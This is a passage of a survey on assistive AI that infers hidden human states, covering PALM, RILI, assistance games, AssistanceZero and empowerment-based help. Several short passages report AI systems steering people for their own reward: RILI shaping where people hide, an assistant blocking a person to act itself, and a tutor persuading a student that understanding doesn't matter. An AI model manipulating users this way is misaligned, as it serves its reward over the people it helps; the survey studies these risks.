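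On a section with sharp turns, the assistant increased average track progress by 72 for drivers who wanted to overtake and by 61 for those who wanted to stay behind. A similar assistant without labels reduced it by 11 and 21, respectively. But results varied widely between drivers, and the assistant with labels did not always help them do what they intended. On a straight section, drivers who preferred the right had more collisions and did worse by their own objective. DeCastro and colleagues did not test real drivers.

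### PALM and people outside the training set

*Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) tests how well learned codes work for simulated people unlike any in training. In these tests, the ratio C in the regret bound is infinite, so the bound offers no guarantee. The paper's method is called PALM (Prediction-based Assistive Latent eMbedding).

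In the simpler of their two main tasks, a robot arm moves a person, represented by a point, towards a target that only the person knows. The target lies at a fixed distance in some direction. When the robot touches the person, the person pushes at a right angle to that direction, with a strength that varies between people. The robot must therefore learn to interpret the push and compensate for it. It trained on 36 people with targets in three quarters of the circle and was tested on 12 people with targets in the remaining quarter.

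In the other task, a robot arm on a wheelchair scratches an itch for someone with limited movement. Only the person knows where on their right arm the itch is. He and colleagues created the simulated people by training them together with a robot, and made some of them less active by penalising movement. They divided the person's arm into four regions and kept one for testing. The three versions of the task, from easiest to hardest, had itches along a line, itches anywhere on the arm, and people with different levels of activity.

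PALM's encoder reads the last four time steps and produces a code of four numbers, from which a decoder predicts the person's next action, u. Training minimises

‖D(e) − u‖² + c · KL(E(h) ‖ N(0, 1))

The first term is the squared error of the decoder D. The second uses the KL divergence to measure how far the encoder's output, a probability distribution over codes, is from a standard normal distribution. It is a form of *regularisation* that encourages similar people to have nearby codes, and c sets its strength. He and colleagues trained the encoder and policy together, using the reward and the actions of an expert robot that has access to the hidden location. They collected the expert's actions with DAgger.

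They compared PALM with several alternatives:

- ordinary networks that go straight from the history to an action;
- RMA, a method from walking robots, which gives the policy a description or arbitrary identity number for each training person and then learns to infer the resulting code from the history;
- LILI, which predicts the next observation and the reward;
- a version of RILI, which predicts only the reward.

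In the reaching task, every method helped people from the training set reach their targets, because the robot had received rewards and expert advice for those people. As long as the encoder gave different people different codes, the policy could learn the right action for each code separately, however the codes were arranged. A new person gets a code that the policy was not trained on, and the policy will probably act sensibly only if nearby codes belong to people who need similar help.

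The targets lie on a circle, so the codes should ideally form a ring, with a blob in the middle for the moments before contact, when all people look alike. Only PALM's action prediction produced the ring, and regularisation made it smoother. The test people's codes partly filled the ring's missing quarter. That quarter had training targets on both sides, so no new target was more than about 45 degrees from the trained range, and the test was closer to filling a gap in the data than to going beyond it.

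People with different hidden states can produce the same reward even when their actions differ. Suppose the robot moves the person straight to the right, and the reward depends on the distance to the target. Targets 60 degrees above and below that line then give the same reward, but people with those targets push in different directions. He et al. suggest that reward prediction failed to produce the ring because of this kind of ambiguity. They think RMA failed because its descriptions of people contain no information about how those people act.

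The table gives scores as a share of what a robot with full information would achieve.

| Version | Reaching | Itch on a line | Itch anywhere | Varied activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PALM, familiar people | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| PALM, unfamiliar people | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| With adaptation during use | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Without action prediction | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
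| Without regularisation | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Encoder trained first, then frozen | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary recurrent network | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

All rows except the first are for unfamiliar people. PALM beat the ordinary recurrent network in every task, but its reaching score fell by about half with unfamiliar people. Its regret, meaning its loss relative to full information, rose from 0.28 to 0.62.

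The scores are weaker evidence for action prediction than the picture of the ring. In the reaching task, action prediction raised the score from 0.30 to 0.38, but the standard deviation over three training runs was 0.10. For itches on a line, the version without it did slightly better than PALM before adaptation. The clearest gain was for itches anywhere on the arm, from 0.45 to 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.02. Regularisation raised the score from 0.32 to 0.38 in the reaching task, though results there varied a lot between runs. For people with varied activity, it raised the score from 0.23 to 0.26, with much less variation between runs.

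The frozen encoder did worst, probably because it learned from the expert robot's interactions and then had to interpret the different histories that the learner's actions produced. Keurulainen and colleagues also trained their encoder in advance, but they did not have this problem because their walkers moved without help while the helper watched.

High scores with familiar people don't reliably predict high scores with new ones. He and colleagues also tried a network design that computes a code at every intermediate step. For itches anywhere on the arm, this design scored higher than PALM with familiar people (0.70 versus 0.58) but lower with unfamiliar people (0.31 versus 0.49).

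PALM's advantage was smaller in an additional task where the robot washed a patch of skin on the person's forearm. He and colleagues think this is because the robot can succeed just by keeping contact while the person turns their arm to help. They expect PALM to work best for people similar to those in the training set, and it has no safe fallback for people who are very different from them.

PALM's success also depends on people differing in ways that vary smoothly. If the target moves by ten degrees, the person's push and the best response both turn by ten degrees, so the robot can work out the response to a new target from the responses to nearby ones. A new misconception about algebra may not lie between two known ones, and then an assistant can't work out which explanation to give even from a well-arranged code.

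The short window is another limitation for tasks where evidence builds up slowly. The tutor trained on the old mix would earn 0.79 in the new school if it could use only its last four observations, compared with 0.86 if it could use all ten.

### RILI and people who change how they respond

A person may respond to an assistant in one way today and another way next week. RILI, short for "Robustly Influencing Latent Intent", tries to identify which rule a partner is currently following. Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022), in *RILI*, used an encoder that reads the last four interactions as a whole. Parekh and Losey (2023), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, split the code into two parts. The partner's *strategy* is what they do during one interaction, and their *dynamics* are the rule by which they change strategy between interactions. The system works as follows:

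1. A strategy encoder turns the robot's states, actions and rewards from each interaction into ten numbers.
2. A dynamics encoder reads the last four strategies and produces a code for the partner's rule.
3. A predictor uses the latest interaction, its strategy and the rule to predict the next strategy.
4. A decoder uses the predicted strategy and the robot's movements to predict the robot's reward. The prediction errors train the whole system.

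The policy then acts on the predicted strategy and rule, along with a measure of how uncertain the prediction is.

In one simulated game, the robot tries to catch a partner who hides somewhere on a circle. Between rounds, each partner moves round the circle by a fixed step, which differs from partner to partner. The robot can infer the step only from several hiding places in a row. Over 30,000 rounds with about 300 partners, RILI performed nearly as well as a robot that was told where the partner was. LILI, which assumes that everyone follows the same rule, did no better than a method that has no model of the partner and usually heads for the centre. RILI also still performed well with its first five partners after it had played with all the others.

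Parekh and Losey tested RILI with partners outside its training range. They asked people online how they would escape the robot and turned the answers into four new rules for partners, such as moving to the point opposite the robot. The robot's reward fell when it met partners who followed these rules, then recovered over 1,000 rounds as it continued to learn.

In a study with 11 people, the robot tried to pick the same coloured block as the person. It had practised for 10,000 rounds with simulated people who followed three rules, and then played 30 rounds with each participant. RILI matched more blocks than LILI for ten of the 11 participants. LILI picked the middle block 87 per cent of the time, which is a safe choice when the robot can't predict the person. The exception was a participant who used a rule the robot had practised with when playing LILI, and a new one when playing RILI. The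 researchers had asked participants to keep to one pattern, so the study provides little evidence about people who change their rule partway through.

RILI needs to know the reward after every interaction, which is a drawback for assistants. A robot can measure its distance from a block, but a tutor can't directly measure whether a student has understood. He and colleagues chose action prediction for this reason. RILI also maximises the robot's reward, which may differ from the person's. In a game of tag with 22 people, it learned to make them hide more often in the half of the circle that was easier for it to reach.

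### A bound for new people from the same population

Parekh and Losey also derive a limit on how badly RILI can do with new partners. Suppose that its cost for each interaction lies between 0 and 1, and that L_N is its average cost with N partners it has met. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its average cost L over the whole population those partners came from satisfies

L ≤ L_N + √[(KL + log(2√N/δ)) / (2N)]

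KL measures how far the codes are, on average, from the standard normal distribution that the encoder starts from. KL is zero if the codes carry no information about the partner, but even then, with δ = 0.05, the bound adds 0.49 to the measured cost for 10 partners, 0.26 for 40 and 0.06 for 1,000. Informative codes increase KL and therefore the amount added, so the bound is loose unless the robot has met many partners.

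In simulation, Parekh and Losey trained RILI with 10, 20, 30 or 40 partners and measured its cost with 1,000 new partners from the same population. The measured cost stayed below the bound each time, and both the cost and the bound fell with more training partners.

The derivation simplifies the policy. Its KL term also covers only the codes, whereas in the theorem it adapts, KL covers everything the system learned from its data. The encoder and the policy also learned their weights from the same N partners, so a network that had memorised those partners might satisfy the formula and still do badly with new ones. The simulated test is therefore better support for the bound than the derivation is.

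The bound also assumes that new partners come from the same population as the old ones. If the mix changes but no kind of partner becomes more than C times as common, the argument behind the regret bound limits the loss with new partners to C · L. With L = 0.3 and C = 3, the limit is 0.9, which is almost useless on a scale from 0 to 1. For a kind of partner that never occurred in training, the argument gives no limit below 1.

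### Adapting the encoder during use

An assistant can improve its codes for a new person by continuing to train the encoder while it works with them. PALM can do this without rewards or labels, because the person's actions show whether its predictions were right. He and colleagues collected 2,500 time steps (150 seconds) of interaction with each new person. They then made one to five small updates to the encoder and decoder and left the policy unchanged. This raised the scores for unfamiliar people by 0.01 to 0.05.

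RILI can adapt in a similar way, but it uses rewards to do so. Parekh and colleagues freeze the policy and retrain the encoder and decoder on interactions with the new partner. The robot then takes between 10 and 80 varied movements from its earlier experience, predicts the reward of each, and carries out the one with the highest predicted reward. In simulations of 500 interactions, this method adapted faster than retraining the whole system or starting from scratch. The method works only if one of the earlier movements suits the new partner.

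They tested this method with 18 people, who each built 35 towers from blocks that a robot passed to them. The robot had a target tower, which it did not reveal, and tried to get people to build it by placing some blocks closer to them than others. A third of the participants built from the ends inwards, which none of the robot's simulated training partners had done. The robot's reward rose for this group and for the two groups with familiar styles, whereas an earlier method called SILI gave fluctuating results. However, only about three people tested each combination of method and style. The reported statistical test also appears to count each person's last five towers as independent results, which would overstate the certainty.

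A model that adapts to little data can fit chance events. Suppose the tutor uses ten exercises to re-estimate how often a student who knows the procedure slips. If the true probability is 0.2, the student will slip four or more times in 12 per cent of such sets, and the tutor will then estimate a probability of at least 0.4. If the tutor gives its old estimate of 0.2 the weight of 20 earlier exercises, four slips raise the estimate only to 0.27. Taking a few small training steps has a similar effect, because it keeps the encoder close to what it learned before. He and colleagues chose the size and number of steps by practising adaptation on the people in the training data, and used separate data to check for overfitting.

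Better predictions do not guarantee better help, either. Some of the students described earlier know the procedure but show the warning sign with probability 0.8, as students with the misconception usually do. A tutor that gives such a student the code for the misconception already predicts their answers correctly, so further training on those answers will not correct the mistake. Training on rewards could correct it, because full explanations would receive less reward than expected, but only if the tutor can measure how well its help worked.

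### Language models that infer what a user knows or wants

A large language model has learned from so many people's writing that a designer can prompt it to infer a user's state without training a separate encoder. The interaction history is then the conversation, which *STALE* (2026) describes as sparse, partial evidence of a user state that keeps changing.

One approach describes the possible states in words. *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026) starts with several descriptions of what the user might need. For each description, the system instructs the language model to act as a user with that need, then scores the user's actual reply by the average log-probability the model assigns per token (a word or part of a word). The system converts these scores into probabilities for the possible needs. This resembles Bayesian inverse planning, with the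 language model as the response model.

Averaging makes the method more cautious than Bayes' rule. If one description makes each of 20 tokens 10 per cent more probable than another does, the whole reply is 6.7 times as probable under that description, but the per-token average differs by a factor of only 1.1. This caution may be sensible when the language model is a rough guide to how real people write, but the results are not a true posterior.

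A designer can also prompt a language model to do the whole inference. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) instructs a model to carry out "Incremental Bayesian Belief Updating" and return the user's inferred state in a fixed format. The states include stages such as contemplating a change and preparing for it. The model may not perform the calculation that the prompt specifies, so the designer has to check the stated probabilities against what users later say or do.

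A correct inference helps only if the model acts on it. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) tested inferring mental states and acting on them separately, in a persuasion game where the player chose which information to disclose to another agent. OpenAI's o1-preview did far better than human players when it was told the agent's mental states. It had more trouble when it had to discover them through conversation, and did worse than people.

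*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested models on tasks in which a player has to act on what others know instead of describing it. Models released before mid-2025 failed all the tasks, while later ones reached human level at modelling others. How well models did this depended on how much they had to keep track of at once. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, still describes the link between a model's representations of beliefs and its planning as brittle, and notes that it often has to be activated explicitly. A tutor built on a language model may therefore work better if it writes down what the student seems to believe before choosing how to help.

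*Hear2Act* (2026) provides a way to test this two-step approach for spoken requests. In one condition, the model chooses its next action from the recording and the transcript. In the other, it first uses the recording to write a note about the speaker's state, then chooses its action from the transcript and that note. *TOM-SWE* (2025) makes a similar comparison for programming assistants. One version of the assistant works with a second agent that maintains a model of the user, another searches earlier conversations itself, and a third has no explicit user model. The comparison measures whether the code passes its tests and how satisfied a simulated user is. The test results show more directly whether the user model improved the help.

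Training a language model to infer hidden states raises a problem when the helper it imitates knows more than it does. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) includes a prompt that gives an assistant a simulated user's actual thoughts, feelings and relevant memories. If a designer trained another model to imitate the assistant's replies without that information, it could develop the same self-delusion as models trained to imitate human tutors.

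None of these comparisons shows that a language model's inferences stay accurate when the mix of users changes. The persuasion game and Ackerman's tasks measure ability in a fixed setting, and simulated users can be unfamiliar only in ways that the simulator allows. In *KnowSim* (2026), the simulated user can't bring up a concept they are unaware of, and a good explanation raises their knowledge of a concept by one step, subject to limits such as cognitive overload. It therefore tests only whether an assistant can follow a user who learns by these rules.

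## Training the assistant inside an assistance game

Learned encoders and most explicit models assume that people act the same way whether or not an assistant is watching. But people who want help often act to make themselves understood. A student who knows her tutor can see her work may write out a step she would normally do in her head, so that the tutor can find her mistake. An *assistance game* accounts for this by modeling the person and the assistant as two players with the same goal.

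### The game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a game between a human and a robot. It begins with a draw of a world state s and a parameter θ, which describes what the person wants. The person sees θ and the robot does not. At each step the person takes an action u, the robot takes an action a, and both receive the same payoff R(s, u, a; θ). A solution is a pair of policies, π_H for the person and π for the robot, that maximises

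J(π_H, π) = E[Σ_t γ^(t−1) · R(s_t, u_t, a_t; θ)]

where γ discounts later payoffs. In the terms used so far, θ is part of the human state z, and the initial draw comes from the starting distribution ρ.

Classical IRL assumes that the person acts optimally as if alone. In the game, a better-informed robot gives better help, which affects the payoff. The robot may therefore act to learn, and the person may choose an action because it informs the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a person who acts as they would alone can lower the payoff for both players.

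Once the designer fixes the person's policy, the robot faces an ordinary POMDP, with θ as a hidden part of the state and the person's policy as the response model. Finding the best pair of policies also reduces to a POMDP, but a harder one, because a single planner has to choose, at every step, what the person should do for each possible θ. With three human actions and ten goals, there are 3^10, or 59,049, ways to assign an action to each goal. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the person has full information to make the problem exponentially smaller. The method also works for people who are not perfectly rational.

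The players must also start with the same probabilities for θ. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that an efficient solution might be for the person to simply transmit θ somehow, after which both players pursue it. Real people and their assistants have not agreed on a code for doing this, so the game leaves out much of the practical difficulty.

The shared prior matters when the mix of people changes. A student who thinks the tutor expects simple slips may make an extra effort to show that she is more deeply confused. The response model then depends on what people think the assistant expects. When these beliefs differ between training and use, the dynamics are shared only if z includes the beliefs.

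### Acting to be understood

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, solve the game for people who teach as they act. The person is *pedagogic*, which means that they take into account what the robot will infer from each action. The robot is *pragmatic*, which means that it interprets each action as the choice of someone who does this. The person follows a Boltzmann rule:

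P(u | s, b, a, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, u, a; θ))

Here b is the robot's current posterior, and Q is the payoff the two can expect, including from the help the robot will give after seeing u. The robot uses the same probabilities to update its posterior by Bayes' rule, so an action's value depends on how the robot will interpret it, and that interpretation depends on the action's value under each goal. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the last step to find values that satisfy both the choice rule and the update.

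In their example, a person wants soup, but the robot initially assigns more probability to salad. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Only salad needs spinach, and only the robot can purée the tomatoes for soup. The person waits on her second turn. A *literal* robot, which assumes that she acts as if the robot already knew the recipe, fails to infer that she wants soup. A *pragmatic* robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it concludes that she wants soup, and the two complete the dish.

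In simulations with four recipes and β = 5, the pragmatic-pedagogic pair cooked the right dish 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for a literal robot paired with a person who ignored what it was inferring. With much noisier people (β = 1), the figures were 29 and 24 per cent. Both the robot and the person differ between the two pairs, so these results do not show how a pragmatic robot would do with people who don't signal.

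Several conventions can also be consistent. If a person can press a blue or a red button to request a blue or a red object, "blue means red" works as well as "blue means blue", provided that both players follow it. People usually settle on the obvious convention, but the equations don't require a robot to do so.

The model also assumes that the person knows the robot's posterior. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead models a person who uses a particle filter to estimate the posterior from the robot's actions. The robot still plans as if that estimate were correct. The method can also fail when people's choices are so random that they no longer indicate which goal the person has.

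### When people do not signal as expected

A robot can wrongly assume that a person is signalling, or wrongly assume that they aren't, and Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, work out which mistake is worse. Suppose a robot watches someone walk along a pavement and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person takes either route with equal probability, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, lowers the probability that grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3, while a pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is pedagogic, lowers it from 1/2 to zero. When grass is allowed and the person is literal, the pragmatic robot is therefore certain and wrong half the time, because the person takes the pavement half the time.

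The general result covers every game with a shared payoff U. Let H₀ be the literal person and H₁ the pedagogic one, and let R₀ and R₁ be the robots that respond best to each of them. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first and last inequalities hold because each robot is the best partner for the kind of person it assumes. The middle inequality holds because a pedagogic person, by definition, does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal person does. A literal robot with a pedagogic person therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person, whose actions it wrongly treats as signals.

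Milli and Dragan also used demonstrations by 60 people in grid worlds where each of three tile colours could be safe or make the player lose points. Some participants only had to score points, while others knew that a learner would see what they did. The pragmatic robot inferred the safe colours less accurately than the literal one when people were only scoring points. It also did slightly worse when people were trying to teach, even though its model of teaching used the settings that best matched such demonstrations, but this difference was not significant.

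This is probably because people differ in how much they teach, but estimating that difference for each person did not help. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict people's actions better and still lead to worse inferences about what they want, so choosing a response model by predictive accuracy alone is risky.

### Signals that override the starting mix

The choice between a literal and a pragmatic assistant also depends on how much the starting distribution might change. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth.

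Someone who wants the wide shape has to put their block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape, and ignores what the robot will infer, is equally likely to put it at the side or on top. If the robot's prior probability for the wide shape is b, a literal robot that sees a block at the side raises it to

2b / (1 + b)

This is below one half whenever b is below 1/3, so the robot finishes the tall shape. If the person puts the block on top instead, the robot puts the last block at the side and again finishes the tall shape, so the person can't get the wide shape whatever they do.

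A pragmatic robot also considers how the person's choice would look to a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose b is 0.2 and the imagined literal robot follows a Boltzmann rule with β = 1. It would spoil the tall shape 34 per cent of the time after a block at the side, but only 12 per cent after a block on top, so someone who wants the tall shape should choose the top. If people reliably make the better choice, a block at the side means the wide shape, whatever the value of b. This inference depends on the imagined robot making mistakes. If it always picked the more probable shape, both placements would be equally safe for someone who wanted the tall one, and a block at the side would no longer be a clear signal.

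The paper proves that this single round of reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies in *action-separable* games, where every goal has signals that no other goal shares and sending them carries no penalty. An algorithm can check the condition and find the policies in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player. The result does not cover games in which two goals share a best signal, and the only test is a calculation for the block example.

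In such games, a new mix does no harm as long as people signal. Suppose 20 per cent of people want the wide shape in training and 60 per cent want it in use. The table shows how often each robot builds the wrong shape if both keep the training prior:

| Robot | People | Wrong shape in training | Wrong shape in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Either kind | 20% | 60% |
| Pragmatic | All signal | 0% | 0% |
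| Pragmatic | None signal | 40% | 20% |

When people do not signal, the literal robot does better under the training mix, as Milli and Dragan's theorem implies, but worse under the new mix. The theorem assumes that each robot responds best to the mix it faces. A designer who is unsure of the mix has to weigh the risk of a wrong prior against the risk that people do not signal.

### AssistanceZero and a very large set of goals

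These examples have between two and eight possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game with more than 10^400 possible goals. It is based on Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The person has a house blueprint that the assistant can't see. The grid has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which can hold one of ten kinds of block (including air), and a player has over 20,000 possible actions. Both players gain 1 point for every correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 point for every incorrect one.

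The researchers first kept a simulated person's behaviour fixed and trained an assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that does not plan ahead with a model. The simulated person alone completed 71 per cent of a house using 200 placements and removals. The basic PPO assistant built none of the house, and the best of many variants built 7 per cent.

Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because it had to use a very noisy reward to learn how to predict the house and, at the same time, how to act on that prediction. The reward also depends on what the person does. Early in training, the assistant's blocks are usually wrong, so it learns to stop placing them. The best variant rewarded the assistant only for its own actions, but this changes the objective of the game. The researchers note that such an assistant may gain by preventing the person from acting so that it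 can do the work itself.

AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, an algorithm that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with search. A recurrent network reads the history and produces four outputs: the probability of each kind of block at each position in the finished house, the probability of each action the person might take next, a set of promising actions for the assistant, and an estimate of the future payoff. The assistant then simulates many possible continuations:

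1. It picks an action that looks good or that it has rarely tried.
2. It draws the person's action from the predicted probabilities.
3. It works out the new state and averages the payoff over the predictions about the house.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it has not yet explored, then uses the estimated future payoff there to update the value of the actions that led to it.

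During training, the network learns to predict the true house, the person's actions and the total payoff, and to suggest the actions that the search preferred.

The predictions about the house are an approximate posterior. They give separate probabilities for each position, so a single prediction cannot represent that two walls have the same unknown height. This matters little when choosing the next block, because each block affects the reward separately and the network makes a new prediction after every simulated step.

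On houses outside the training set, AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the structure. The simulated person's actions fell from 200 to 158, and the completed share of the house rose from 71 to 80 per cent. Turning off the search during testing made no difference, so the search helped through training. Without recurrent memory, the assistant contributed almost nothing, which suggests it used the history to work out the goal.

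These results depend on the simulated person, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated people. Two maximised reward, three imitated recordings of people, and three combined imitation with search. The recordings covered only 18 games by five people. The table shows four of the eight, with the imitators trained on all 18 games. Lower prediction error is better.

| Simulated person | Error in predicting people's actions | House completed alone in 10 minutes |
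|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward maximiser (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward maximisers were too efficient, while the imitators accumulated small errors that slowed them down. Each assistant trained with one simulated person and was then tested with all the others. Assistants trained with the combined models generally did best, and those trained with reward maximisers did worst.

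Sixteen people then each built a different house that was not in the training set. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate people, and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7, and the human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it could remove several others.

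The test houses are new goals, but they come from the same collection as the training houses, so the tests do not deliberately change the mix of goals. The response model changes when one simulated person is replaced with another, or with a real person who has their own skills and habits. No test systematically varies what people know, believe or remember, and everyone had access to the blueprint. The AssistanceZero results are therefore good evidence that an assistant can infer a complicated new goal, but not that it can recognise a new misconception.

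Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language-model assistants in the same way, with messages as actions and another language model as the user. For a programming assistant, the hidden goal could be a set of tests that the user does not see. The assistant would then get no reward for persuading the user that faulty code worked. How well the assistant learned to help would still depend on how realistic the simulated user was.

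### Learning the game during use

AssistanceZero's policy is fixed before anyone uses it. By contrast, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies players who keep learning over T rounds. In each round, the person sees the current preference θ and acts. The assistant sees only that action and responds, then both receive a payoff between 0 and 1. Preferences can change from round to round in any pattern, but the sequence is fixed in advance, so the assistant cannot influence it.

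Regret here compares the players' total payoff with that of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. One policy gives the person an action for each preference, and the other gives the assistant a response to each human action. This standard is weaker than the state-informed benchmark because the assistant in the pair still has to rely on the person's action. The researchers also multiply the pair's payoff by 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If the best pair would earn 0.90 per round, the players' average is guaranteed to eventually approach at least 0.57.

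The factor of 0.63 comes from treating the assistant's policy as a menu. Each item pairs a human action with the assistant's response, and the person picks the best item for their current preference. Adding an item helps less when the menu already has good ones. For problems with diminishing returns of this kind, efficient algorithms can guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, of the best possible result. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more in this game unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false.

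The person also has to run a learning algorithm, which uses past preferences to plan a policy for both players and changes that plan rarely enough for the assistant to adapt. The assistant learns the best response to each human action separately, and must see the payoff after every round. Over T rounds, the shortfall per round shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code the person can use to send the assistant a new policy, halving it takes about four times as many.

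This guarantee applies to players who learn from payoffs in the new rounds, and it allows heavy losses while they learn, so it doesn't show that a trained policy will transfer to a new mix. The assistant in the benchmark pair ignores everything before the person's latest action. If a preference lasts for many rounds, an assistant that uses the history could beat the benchmark. The paper leaves long interactions with a fixed preference as an open problem.

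### When help changes the person

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove fundamental limits to learning when preferences can depend on earlier rounds. Help often changes what a person later prefers, so the payoff must specify which changes in the person count as help.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) introduces a model in which θ can change and the AI system can influence it. The paper shows that existing alignment methods may systematically reward questionable influence in this setting.

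For example, suppose a student wants to learn algebra, and the best tutoring is worth 0.6 per lesson to her. If she only wanted to finish her homework, ready-made answers would be worth 1 per lesson. The tutor could spend the first of ten lessons, for a reward of 0, persuading her that understanding doesn't matter, then give her answers in the other nine. If the reward depends on her current preferences, persuading her earns 9 in total and teaching her earns 6. If it depends on her original preferences, under which answers are worth 0.1 per lesson, persuading her earns only 0.9. But a tutor rewarded by original preferences would also get no credit for helping a bored student become interested in algebra.

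Teaching a skill raises a similar problem. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies people learning to fly a racing drone in a simulator. An AI coach blends an expert's control signals with the learner's, and too much help can leave the learner dependent on it. Wang and colleagues argue that this is not an assistance game, because the learner and the coach have different payoffs. The learner wants to fly well now and is willing to rely on the coach, while the coach's payoff is how well the learner would fly without help.

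The coach trained with simulated learners whose skill could change after each success or failure. In this model, beginners gain most from successes, while skilled learners gain more from failures. In training, the coach was rewarded for increases in the learners' skill, which it could observe directly. With real people, it inferred their skill at each gate on the course from how quickly they passed through it.

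Each of three groups of 11 people had about 40 minutes of training with a different coach. The researchers then compared their unassisted flights before and after:

| Coach | Reduction in lap time | Reduction in failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Adapts to skill and position on the course | 27.9% | 3.52 |
| Reduces help on a fixed schedule | 11.3% | 2.00 |
| Intervenes as little as possible | 6.2% | 1.11 |

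Only the adaptive coach's group improved significantly on both measures. Direct comparisons between the groups favoured the adaptive coach but gave p-values between 0.09 and 0.16, so the study does not establish that it was better than the other two. No group practised without a coach, so part of each improvement may come from practice alone.

### Helping without inferring what people want

An assistant can also try to increase a person's *empowerment*, or how much their actions affect what happens next, without inferring their goals. If every door in a corridor is locked, the person ends up in the same place whichever door they push. If the assistant unlocks two doors and the person is equally likely to use either, they have one bit of influence over which room they reach.

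*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) turns this idea into a reward for reinforcement learning:

r(s, a, u) = (φ(s, a, u) − φ(s, a)) · ψ(g)

Here g is a possible future state, and φ and ψ are learned vectors. The product φ(s, a, u) · ψ(g) measures how strongly the current state s, the assistant's action a and the person's action u predict g. The product φ(s, a) · ψ(g) leaves out the person's action, so the difference between the two products is large when that action made g more likely. The algorithm learns the vectors from interactions between the person and the assistant. The experiments include people who change their policy while the assistant learns.

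*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to programming assistants, whose suggestions often start well and then implement the wrong functions. An empowering assistant might write routine code or finish a line, leaving the developer to decide what the program should do. The paper's method, Empower, trains language-model assistants without human feedback or interaction. The results support Empower as a proof of concept for code generation, a favourable case because programs contain a lot of routine text.

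This approach uses no prior over goals, so it has none that could become wrong when people's goals change. But the 2024 method takes the person's policy as an input, so it still depends on how people behave. An empowering assistant may also hold back even when the goal is obvious. In the soup example, puréeing the tomatoes rules out salad, so an assistant that only tries to preserve the person's options has a reason to wait even after she has made her wishes clear.

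Empowerment is also a poor guide when the obstacle is a mistaken belief. A student who changes the sign of every term she moves has as much influence over what appears on the page as a student who knows the procedure. To help her, the tutor has to recognise the misconception, or at least have a reward that depends on whether she solves the exercise correctly.

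## Testing the policy on starting states it was not trained for

The tests of AssistanceZero on new houses showed how it handled houses of the kind it had trained on. A designer who expects a different mix of people than in training needs a harder test that also shows why the policy fails, if it does.

### The test procedure

The designer should first write down a claim that the test could prove wrong. "The tutor works for new students" is too vague. A better claim is that the tutor's average regret stays below 0.2 in any school where 10 to 60 per cent of students hold the misconception and the students behave like those in training.

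The next step is to hold out whole kinds of starting states. A random fifth of the students would have about the same mix as the training set. To test an unfamiliar combination, the designer could remove every student who has the misconception and starts on a hard exercise, train on the rest, and test on the removed students. PALM's tests with targets in an unused quarter of the circle followed this pattern. The designer also can't use the held-out students in earlier stages, such as fitting a simulator or choosing between versions of the policy.

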